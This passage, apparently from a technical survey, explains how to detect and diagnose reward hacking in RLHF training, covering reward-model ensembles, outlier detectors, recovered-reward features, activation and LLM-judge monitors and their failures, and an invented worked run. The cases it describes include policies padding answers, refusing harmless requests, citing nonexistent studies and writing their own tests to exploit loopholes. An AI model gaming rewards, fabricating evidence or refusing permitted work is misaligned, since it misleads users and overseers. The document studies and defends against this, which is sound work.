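All three normally start from one pretrained model, so they have the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. A developer who wants only a warning signal can avoid most of the computation by running the ensemble on a few hundred saved answers per checkpoint instead of on every training batch. A held-out reward model from another developer, built on a different base model and different preference data, is likely to reveal more than another copy of the current one, but it may also be a worse model. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different families, their scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended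 questions. Before relying on a held-out model, a developer should check that it agrees with people on a sample of the policy's answers.

### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

A growing spread of score differences, or a falling share of the gain under held-out models, is evidence of member-specific error. The evidence is stronger if people also dislike the answers that only the driving model scores highly. Averaging over members with different pretraining should then help. If people prefer the new answers, the policy may have found improvements that the other members score too low.

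If the ensemble members keep agreeing while human ratings of the answers fall, the likely causes are biased labels and a spurious feature that all the members reward. Human judgements of content-matched pairs can distinguish these causes, which the ensemble cannot do. Without human judgements, agreement is equally consistent with either fault and with real improvement.

A developer can check for shared preferences before starting reinforcement learning by sampling 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the reference policy and finding the answer to each prompt that each member scores highest. The developer then compares these top-scoring answers with the average answer on length, lists, hedging and copied text. A trait that is unusually common in only one member's top-scoring answers suggests a preference specific to that member. If every member's top-scoring answers are much longer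 than average, people should judge whether the extra length is useful, because a policy trained on any combination of those members will probably learn to produce it.

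## Finding the exploited trait inside the models

Comparing answers on length, lists and hedging finds only traits that someone thought to measure. KL and ensemble disagreement cover more traits but don't show which one is being exploited. For example, a policy that pads its answers and one that refuses harmless requests could have the same KL and disagreement. Researchers have recently tried to get more detail from the reward model's internal representation of a response, the change in the policy's responses over training, and the policy's activations while it writes.

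### Outliers in a bottlenecked reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues had suggested measuring how far a response lies from familiar data, since ensemble members can agree on unfamiliar responses and all be wrong. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, its latent representation, before scoring it, and a developer can measure the distance between these lists. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model built for this purpose. It has an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the response the representation can carry.

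InfoRM's encoder is a language model that turns a response into a normal distribution over latent representations. Its decoder, $g$, computes the reward from a random draw $s$ from that distribution. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$, training maximises the average of

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)-\eta\,\big(D_w+D_l\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry term. $D_w$ and $D_l$ are the KL divergences of the encoder's distributions for the two responses from a standard normal, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An encoder that gave every response the same standard normal would make the penalty zero, but the decoder could not distinguish between them. Training therefore separates two kinds of response only if doing so helps predict which one labellers preferred.

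A spurious feature can pass through such a bottleneck. When longer answers tend to win comparisons, length helps predict the labels, so the InfoRM objective favors keeping it. Miao and colleagues did get shorter answers from policies trained against InfoRM than from those trained against an ordinary reward model. The bottleneck may therefore weaken a preference for length, but the objective does not guarantee this.

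To look for exploitation, they compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the representations of the reference policy's responses. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with representation $s$ is

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This measures distance in units of the reference responses' spread. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions, in which the reference responses have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 0.5 away from the mean in the first dimension has a distance of 0.5, and one 0.5 away in the second has a distance of 5.

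If the reference representations follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each new response therefore has a p-value, the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far out. In the example, the p-values are 0.88 and about 4 in a million. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses whose p-value falls below a cut-off such as 0.01.

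The reference policy should then have a MOP of about 1%, but only if the normal assumption holds. Miao and colleagues make it hold approximately by discarding reference responses outside a high-probability region, but this shrinks the estimated spread and makes other responses look more extreme. A developer should therefore compute MOP on a fresh set of reference responses and use the result as the baseline.

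They tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled responses as exploiting if they were overcautious, missed the request, or were verbose or repetitive. These responses lay much further from the reference responses than the policy's other responses did, and the pattern held on fifteen datasets. During training against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the starting one also fell late in training. The main results are plots and don't include miss or false-alarm rates, so they don't show how many exploiting responses a given cut-off would catch.

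Miao and colleagues propose MOP as a signal for stopping training early. The developer computes MOP on responses sampled at regular checkpoints and stops when it climbs well above its early level. In their experiments, InfoRM also detected exploitation of an ordinary reward model, so a developer could train InfoRM on the existing comparisons and use it only as a detector, without using it for the training reward. Measuring distance inside the ordinary reward model worked less well because outliers there did not reliably correspond to exploitation.

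MOP doesn't identify what makes a response unusual, so someone has to read the outliers. They may contain padding, garbled text from a training-loop fault, or a good kind of answer that the reference policy never gave. MOP can also miss a change in how often the policy gives a familiar kind of response. If the reference policy refuses 10% of harmless requests and the trained policy refuses 60%, each refusal may still look ordinary. Comparing the average representations of the two policies' responses would be a better test for such a shift.

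Developers can also use the distance as a penalty by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. With Llama 2 7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers in 57% of comparisons and those from InfoRM with a KL penalty in 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%. Penalising the distance during training makes it less useful as a warning, and the same is true of ensemble disagreement.

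### Recovering the reward that the policy appears to follow

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer a reward that would explain the policy's behaviour. Their method requires samples from the policy before and after training, but not the original reward model or the training logs.

At the closed-form optimum, the ratio of a response's probabilities under the trained and reference policies reveals its reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. To recover that reward, Beigi and colleagues mix one response from the trained policy with four from the reference policy and train a separate network, $R$, to find the trained policy's response. The network gives candidate $i$ the probability

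$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4}e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

This works because the remaining factors are the same for every candidate and cancel.

They checked the method on policies trained against five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained new policies on the recovered rewards, and GPT-4 preferred these to the original trained policies 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

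$R$ learns whatever distinguishes the two policies, including changes that the reward model did not reward. If a greeting spreads by accident from 1% of answers to half, the recovered reward will be about 4.6 points higher for answers that contain it. Likewise, if the GRPO loss made bad answers longer, the recovered reward would favour long bad answers although the reward model did not. A developer who still has the reward model should therefore check any suspicious trait against it with content-matched pairs.

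The next step splits the recovered reward into features. The network computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last hidden layer, so splitting those numbers into parts also splits the score. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilding the hidden layer from a few of them at a time. If pattern $i$ has activation $f_i$ and adds $\omega_i$ to the score per unit of activation, then

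$$R(x,y)\approx c+\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)$$

To find which features are involved in exploitation, Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 responses that they already know to be exploiting. Let $\bar H_i$ be the average of $\omega_i f_i$ on those responses, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be its mean and standard deviation on responses in general. The feature's exploitation score is

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

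They flag a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ exceeds 2. For example, a feature for restating the question might add 0.9 points on exploiting responses and 0.1 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its score $H_i$ is 2.7. A feature for relevant detail might add 1.5 points on exploiting responses but 1.4 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its score is only 0.25.

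The flagged features' combined contribution can then detect exploitation in other responses. The next table compares this detector with the proxy reward and with a simple rule for each setting, such as length for verbosity. It gives the AUROC for all three, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploiting response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is chance). The last column gives the area under the detector's precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision.

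| Setting | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Flagged features | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimization | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Verbosity | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Over-cautious refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Given these averages, the precision above 90% claimed in the abstract can hold only at some thresholds. Length alone did fairly well on verbosity, so the features help most in the other two settings.

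The features also give a fairly detailed picture of the behaviour. The 22 features for verbosity covered needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding, according to GPT-4o's summaries of the text that activated them. The 19 features for refusal covered stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety. The method relied on labelled examples of exploitation in each setting, although Beigi and colleagues write that it found these features without being told what to look for. If most of those examples had been about medicine, the method could have flagged medical vocabulary too. Normal responses on the same topics would be a better comparison than responses in general.

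Retraining gives better evidence that the features matter. When Beigi and colleagues continued training with a reward that penalised the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the synthetic setting, the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. A control run that penalised an equal number of randomly chosen features would help to show how much of the improvement came from the choice of features rather than from further training.

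### Monitors on the policy's activations

IR³ examines a policy after training has finished. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) looks for exploitation while a model is still writing. The researchers used School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that satisfy a stated scoring rule without properly doing the task. They took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained one copy of each on these answers and a control copy on ordinary instructions.

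At each token, sparse autoencoders convert the activations in the model's last four layers into features. After these features are compressed, a linear classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the activations came from the copy trained to exploit. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on copies trained on mixtures of the two datasets, none of which had been used to build it. The table uses the F1 score to compare the monitor's classifications with GPT-4o's. The score is high only if the monitor has few false alarms and few misses.

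| Exploiting examples in the training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

How early the monitor can detect exploitation depends on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal for Llama was strongest near the start and then declined, while the signal for Qwen grew towards the end. For Falcon, the signal rose late when only 5% or 10% of the training data consisted of exploiting examples, and was spread more evenly across the reasoning when the share was larger. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. A developer could therefore stop a Llama response early, but would have little advance warning with Qwen.

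The classifier may partly be detecting differences in training data rather than exploitation. The two copies learned from different datasets, and every token from the first copy is labelled as exploiting, even where it does the task honestly. School of Reward Hacks also contains honest answers to the same tasks, and training the control copy on those would be a stricter test. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they used one benchmark, few models and a language model as judge, and that the features and classifiers may be less stable on other data.

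The method is also hard to use during RLHF because it needs a copy of the model that exploits in a known way, which a developer facing an unknown fault doesn't have. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one would remove the need for that copy, but the classifier would then detect every effect of training, including real improvement.

### What each method needs and returns

| | InfoRM | IR³ | Activation monitor |
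|---|---|---|---|
| Special model | A bottlenecked reward model | A network for the recovered reward, and a sparse autoencoder | Sparse autoencoders and classifiers |
| Access to the policy | Responses only | Responses only, before and after training | Weights, or activations during generation |
| Examples of exploitation | None | About 100–500 labelled responses | A copy trained to exploit, and a control |
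| Output | Unusual responses and their share | Features and their contributions to reward | A probability for each token and response |
| Names the trait | No | Yes, if the examples cover it | No |

InfoRM is the method best suited to detecting an unfamiliar kind of exploitation because it needs no examples of that kind. Once people have labelled the responses it flags, those responses could also serve as the examples that IR³ needs. I can't be sure this combination works, since neither experiment tested it.

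Identifying the exploited trait does not establish the cause of the exploitation, and each possible cause needs a different repair. If IR³ identifies restatement, the reward model may have learned a spurious preference for it, labellers may have liked it, or the loss may have favoured longer answers.

### How far a monitor's results carry over

A language model can also act as a monitor by reading responses and judging whether they exploit the task. This requires no access to the monitored model's weights, but good results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tests six monitors on about 5,000 responses from six of those datasets. Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain records of models using tools over many steps. The table leaves out one monitor that could not be tested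 on MALT.

| Monitor | AUROC, all sources | False alarms | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

On MALT and TRACE, the monitor that was weakest overall was the most accurate of the five. The stronger monitors' AUROC fell along with their accuracy (from 0.978 to 0.878 for Qwen 3.5 Flash), so the alarm threshold doesn't explain their decline. Tool use may not be the reason either, because the sources also differ in length, format and the kinds of exploitation they contain, and some may have less reliable labels.

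Training a monitor didn't remove this dependence. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one source but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, the dataset behind the activation monitor. Monitors that read activations may transfer differently from monitors that read text, but this result is a good reason to test activation monitors on other data before relying on them.

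Removing the reasoning from responses raised the AUROC of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set. A developer who changes the response format therefore needs to test the monitor again.

Exploitation of a learned reward model may be harder to detect than these figures suggest. The four stronger monitors in the table were 91% to 95% accurate on responses that gamed a measure of style, such as a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives because its score depended partly on positive words. But prompts in School of Reward Hacks give the monitor the scoring rule, and therefore what a response might be gaming, while an ordinary user's question doesn't describe the reward model.

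False alarms also matter more when exploitation is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of exploiting responses and wrongly flags 3.5% of the others. If 1% of responses are exploiting, the monitor flags 4.4% of all responses, and about four in five of those alarms are false. If exploitation grows to 10%, it flags 12.2%. The rise between checkpoints is therefore easier to interpret than any single alarm, provided the false-alarm rate doesn't change with the policy's style. People can check this by reading a sample of flagged responses from each checkpoint.

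## Working from symptoms to a cause: the order of tests and a worked case

A rising alarm rate from a monitor can have several causes, as can longer answers or growing ensemble disagreement. To narrow them down, a developer has to run several tests and ask which cause would produce all the results.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows how each cause should affect six signals. (E) marks predictions that an experiment supports, and the rest are inferences from how the cause works. The matched-pair effect is for the suspected trait. Held-out quality means the judgement of people with enough time and knowledge to judge well.

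| Cause | Length | Matched-pair effect | KL growth | Sampler-learner gap | Ensemble disagreement | Held-out quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared spurious feature | Grows if length is the feature (E) | Positive (E) | No typical shape | Small | Low | Stalls or falls (E) |
| Biased labels | Grows if raters liked length | Positive | No typical shape | Small | Low | Stalls or falls |
| Member-specific error | No fixed direction | Positive in one model only | No typical shape | Small | Rises (E) | Falls (E) |
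| Noise selection | No trend | Near zero | No typical shape | Small | Steady | Rises less than the score |
| Heavy-tailed error | Little change | Near zero for typical answers | Can stay very low | Small | High on a few answers | Little change |
| Length-weighted loss | Grows, mostly in bad answers (E) | Near zero | Steeper per answer than per token | Small | No clear change | Holds or rises (E) |
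| Sampler-learner mismatch | Can shrink (E) | Near zero | Spikes | Large on some tokens (E) | May rise | Falls with the score (E) |
| Real improvement | No fixed direction | Near zero, or positive and readers agree | No typical shape | Small | May rise | Rises |

Experiments support only 10 of the 48 entries, and none of those 10 is in the row for biased labels, which the gold-model experiments could not include.

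*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a spurious feature makes quality stall. Each experiment added one known bias to the reward. One judge model scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus if the answer contained a chosen trait, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the combined reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to earn the bonus.

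Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and tended to begin earlier when the planted trait had accompanied good answers at the start of training. This is a loose pattern from only six runs, but it suggests that a policy may first exploit the traits that are hardest to tell from quality.

Telling a shared spurious feature from biased labels requires new labels on content-matched pairs, because no column separates the two causes. One group of people labels the pairs under the original conditions, and a second group has more knowledge, more time or access to sources. If both groups reject the trait, the reward model has probably learned a spurious feature from sound labels. If only the better-informed group rejects it, the original labels are biased. If both groups like it, the trait may be a real improvement.

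A length-weighted loss is also hard to distinguish from real improvement that needs longer answers. In both cases, length grows, padding doesn't affect the score, and quality can hold or rise. The short run with a constant length divisor can tell them apart.

Each row also describes one cause acting alone. Wang and colleagues point out that exploitation in ordinary training rarely has a single source, and some noise selection occurs in almost every run. The tests are therefore more useful for estimating how much of the gain each cause explains than for ruling out all but one.

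### The order of tests

The tests mostly run from least to most work. The exception is the quality check, which needs human judges but comes first because it determines whether anything needs repair.

1. *Confirm that independent quality has stalled.* People compare answers from several checkpoints with the reference policy's answers. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the sampling error on a win rate is about 5 points each way. The training curves are no substitute: *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that neither the reward score nor the training loss showed whether PPO was optimising correctly. A benchmark with a language model as judge can also miss the fault. One policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges,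 it scored 10.5 and the other policy 8.5.

2. *Exclude training-loop faults.* The developer rescores saved answers outside the training code, compares the sampler's token probabilities with the learner's, and counts truncated answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes on a rule from the documentation of Tinker, a training service: a KL above 0.01 between sampler and learner means that results may be unstable. If the KL is an average over tokens, this rule can miss a mismatch as serious as the one in *LongCat-Next*, whose 3.7 nats come to only 0.004 per token in a 1,000-token answer.

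3. *Correct KL for length.* If the square root of KL per answer bends upwards but the square root of KL per token doesn't, longer answers explain the bend.

4. *Split the reward gain by length.* A low non-length share shows only that the gain came with longer answers.

5. *Run matched pairs on current outputs.* A positive effect shows that the reward model favours the trait, but two of the eight planted biases went unexploited. The developer should therefore also count how often the trait appears in the policy's answers at each checkpoint.

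6. *Compare held-out reward models.* Some should come from the same comparisons and at least one from different data. If only the driving model shows the gain, the error is probably member-specific. If all the models trained on the same comparisons show it and the outside model does not, the comparisons are the likelier source.

7. *Read the highest-scoring responses.* These should be the highest-scoring answers to each prompt, not the highest scores overall. A glance at a few of them costs nothing on the first day, but a systematic reading takes longer because someone has to name the traits and count them.

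Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that does this reading. It contrasts early and late checkpoints, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is, and searches between checkpoints for the point at which it spread. It then reads high-scoring samples and raises no alarm if no guess holds up. Across the six exploiting runs, the better of two versions missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged each step in isolation found nothing in three of the six. A habit such as a closing compliment looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when most late answers have it and few early ones do. (The comparison covered only runs with exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate.)

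### A worked run

This run and its numbers are invented. A developer uses PPO without a KL penalty to train a policy that answers health questions. Before training, its answers average 210 tokens, and 9% of them cite named studies. The developer measures each checkpoint on the same 400 prompts and calculates gains relative to the reference policy.

| | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
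| Gain in proxy reward | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 58% | 57% | 49% |
| Mean length in tokens | 240 | 310 | 390 |
| KL per answer, in nats | 2.4 | 12.4 | 35.1 |
| KL per token, in nats | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Gain under models trained on the same comparisons | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.55 |
| Gain under a model trained on other data | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
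| Answers that cite named studies | 22% | 47% | 78% |

The raters who produced the win rates could look things up. Between steps 400 and 600, the win rate fell by 8 points while proxy reward rose by 0.70. The sampling error on the difference between two win rates is about 7 points, so the fall is probably real and the run is overoptimizing.

The training loop looks sound. Rescoring saved answers outside the training code reproduces the rise in reward. The sampler and learner differ by at most 0.05 on any token, under 1% of answers reach the length cap, and the loss uses a constant divisor.

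The square root of KL per token rises by 0.1 in each successive 200-step stretch, so the policy is moving away from the reference at a steady rate. The square root of KL per answer rises by 1.5, then 2.0, then 2.4 over the same stretches because the answers are getting longer.

At step 600, only 0.26 of the 1.70-point reward gain (15%) remains when the developer compares answers of similar length. Answers are also longer, the win rate is falling and the training loop is sound, so length exploitation is the natural explanation. Many developers would stop testing here and add a length penalty.

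A test on matched pairs contradicts that reading. The developer takes 150 answers from step 600 and makes a longer and a shorter version of each, with the same content and an average difference of 100 tokens. The longer versions score 0.02 lower on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.03. If length itself had earned the other 1.44 points over 180 extra tokens, each token would be worth 0.008 points, and 100 extra tokens would add about 0.8. Those 1.44 points must come from something that the longer answers contain.

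Scores from reward models with different pretraining, trained on the same comparisons, reproduce 91% of the driving model's gain at step 600 and about the same share earlier, so the error is not specific to one ensemble member. Scores from the model trained on other data reproduce 60% of the gain at step 200 and 20% at step 600. On the reference policy's answers, this model's scores correlated with the driving model's at 0.6 within prompts, so selection on noise alone would have kept its share near 60%. The remaining possible causes are the comparisons themselves or something that every model trained on them learned.

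The developer then samples eight answers to each of 50 prompts at step 600 and reads the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each. All 50 of the highest-scoring answers have a section that summarises named studies, compared with 11 of the lowest-scoring. The section averages 260 tokens. Rewriting it to make the same claims at the same length, without naming any study, lowers the score by 2.0 points.

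The share of answers that cite studies rose by 69 percentage points. That rise accounts for 1.38 of the reward gain (0.69 × 2.0), or 81% of it, and for 179 (0.69 × 260) of the 180 tokens by which the answers grew.

The cause could still be a spurious feature or biased labels, so the developer shows 100 of the rewritten pairs to two groups of raters. Those who follow the original instructions, with two minutes per pair and no search engine, prefer the version with named studies in 71 pairs. Those who look the studies up, and find that many don't exist, prefer it in 18. The cause is therefore biased labels, since the original raters rewarded the appearance of evidence. Collecting labels from people who check sources addresses this, whereas a length penalty might only have shortened the sections without removing the nonexistent studies.

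### Confirming the cause by rerunning

A diagnosis like this still rests on observation, so the developer tests it by relabeling the comparisons that involve citations, retraining the reward model, and restarting training from step 200 with everything else fixed. If the diagnosis is right, the share of answers citing studies should stop climbing and the win rate should not fall.

Control runs should start from the same checkpoint and use a reward model retrained on the *old* labels, because retraining with a new seed changes any member-specific errors, which alone could alter the outcome.

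For other diagnoses, the developer would change a different component. They would change the divisor if they suspect a fault in the loss, generate with an engine that matches the learner if they suspect a mismatch between the two, and swap in a reward model with different pretraining if they suspect an error specific to one ensemble member. A length penalty or a stronger KL penalty is a poor test because it can suppress the symptom under several different causes.

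One rerun is weak evidence, because the onset of exploitation varies by chance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured this variation in *SimHack*, using 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the policy write its own tests. They defined onset as the first step where at least half the sampled answers exploited the loophole, and ran each of eight training recipes with ten different seeds.

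They then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average and by 44.5% for the worst recipe. If the median onset across five runs is step 300, an error of about 70 steps is typical, and a single run is even less reliable. A rerun that stays healthy for 70 steps longer than the original may do so by chance.

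SimHack is a small simulator of how exploitation spreads between prompts, trained on ten runs of a cheaper model. It predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%. Onset shifted with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers sampled per prompt, so a diagnostic rerun has to keep all three fixed. A higher rate of exploitation before training did not reliably lead to earlier onset.

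These were loopholes in tests, where a successful exploit immediately earns nearly the full reward. Exploitation of a learned reward model may build up more gradually and vary less between runs, though nobody seems to have measured this on a similar scale.

A simple rank comparison shows how many reruns are enough. Suppose the repair does nothing, and the developer runs $n$ repaired and $n$ control runs. The probability that every repaired run outlasts every control run by luck is

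$$\frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

If the two kinds of run don't differ, the chance that the trait appears in every run of a given kind before any run of the other is 1 in 2 with one run of each, 1 in 6 with two, 1 in 20 with three and 1 in 70 with four. Three of each is a reasonable minimum if the developer can afford them. Otherwise, the developer can learn more from a direct measure, such as the share of answers with the trait at a fixed step, than from when the trait first appears.

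### Two documented cases

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent, a language model that answers questions by running searches. Its reward was the sum of five components, each of which it could earn independently. Reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, because the agent kept improving on the behavioural components.

An invented example shows how adding the components together can hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose each of the five components has a weight of 0.2, accuracy falls from 50% to 30%, and the other four scores rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Total reward rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If wrong answers instead earn nothing, and the other four scores are independent of correctness, average reward falls from 0.30 to 0.23. Verma's fix similarly gated the reward on correctness.

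Programs computed the reward components in this case, not a learned reward model, so the case is not evidence about reward-model error. It does show that logging only the total reward can hide the fault. The same can happen in any run that adds format or length terms to a learned score, and plotting each term separately takes almost no effort. When reward rises and evaluations fall, Verma advises checking the components first and then auditing the behaviour.

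On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers and uses a teacher model's token probabilities as the reward. The training signal for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) averaged this signal over each answer the student gave to mathematics problems before any training, then sorted the answers by that average into ten equal groups.

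With one pair of models, answers in the top group were shorter and more often correct, and training then raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%. With the other pair, a Qwen3-4B teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, answers grew longer, more repetitive and more often truncated towards the top group, and correct answers were rare in every group. After training, 99.4% of that student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The loss converged smoothly for both pairs.

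Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none was severely repetitive. A model that writes well can therefore be a poor judge of another model's answers. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4% in the collapsed run, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the run was improving.

Cui and colleagues then excluded truncated answers from the loss, keeping the teacher, the data and the rest of the recipe fixed. This raised average accuracy over four competition sets by 3.08 points. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.51 and 2.58 points. Separately, they found that starting from a student that had already had supervised training avoided the collapse. Excluding truncated answers would also help if the loss were at fault, so that result alone doesn't implicate the teacher's signal. The sorting provides evidence against the signal because it involved no training.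 The models were small and the tasks were all mathematical.

The same test is easy to run on a learned reward model before RL training starts. The developer samples ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the reference policy, ranks each prompt's answers by reward, and groups answers of the same rank across prompts. A trait that becomes steadily more common towards the top ranks while human ratings do not improve is a likely target for exploitation.

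### Published rules of thumb

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a short checklist for diagnosis. Steady growth in length means a length exploit. A KL above 15 means the policy has diverged too far. Falling diversity of three-word sequences means the policy has collapsed onto a few responses. The guide also recommends reading the 20 highest-reward responses, and says that a flat win rate against the starting model while reward rises confirms exploitation. It suggests rolling back, multiplying the KL coefficient by two or three, and adding a length penalty. The guide includes a disclaimer that readers should verify its claims independently, and some of those claims are better supported than others.

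Length growth cannot identify the cause that the length rule assigns to it. Following the rule in the worked run would have led to the wrong repair, and in the GRPO experiments of Liu and colleagues, the loss itself contributed to the growth. A related check in the guide requires the correlation between length and score to be below 0.2. Five recent reward models had an average within-prompt correlation of 0.10, yet a policy trained against one of them doubled the length of its answers.

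The KL limit of 15 has the least support. Like the guide's healthy range of 3 to 10, it isn't adjusted for answer length or for differences between reward models. It can also miss failures, since severe overoptimization occurs even under strict KL constraints, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

A stopping rule based on the reward model's internal representations may work better. Miao and colleagues used their outlier detector to decide when to stop a Llama 2 7B run, and GPT-4 rated the result above that of a run with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. They did not compare this rule with stopping at a fixed KL.

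Falling diversity is a useful sign of repetition and stock phrases, but the usual measure, the share of sequences that are distinct, also falls as a text gets longer, so it should be compared with its value on reference answers of similar length.

Reading 20 responses is the most informative test on the list for the effort it takes, although 20 is rather few. If a tenth of the top responses share a fault, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that a sample of 20 will contain no example of it. With 50 responses, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

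A flat win rate with rising reward is good evidence of a problem but does not confirm one. With 100 comparisons, the sampling error is about 10 points each way, enough to hide a real gain. Independent noise can also make quality plateau, even when there is no trait to exploit.
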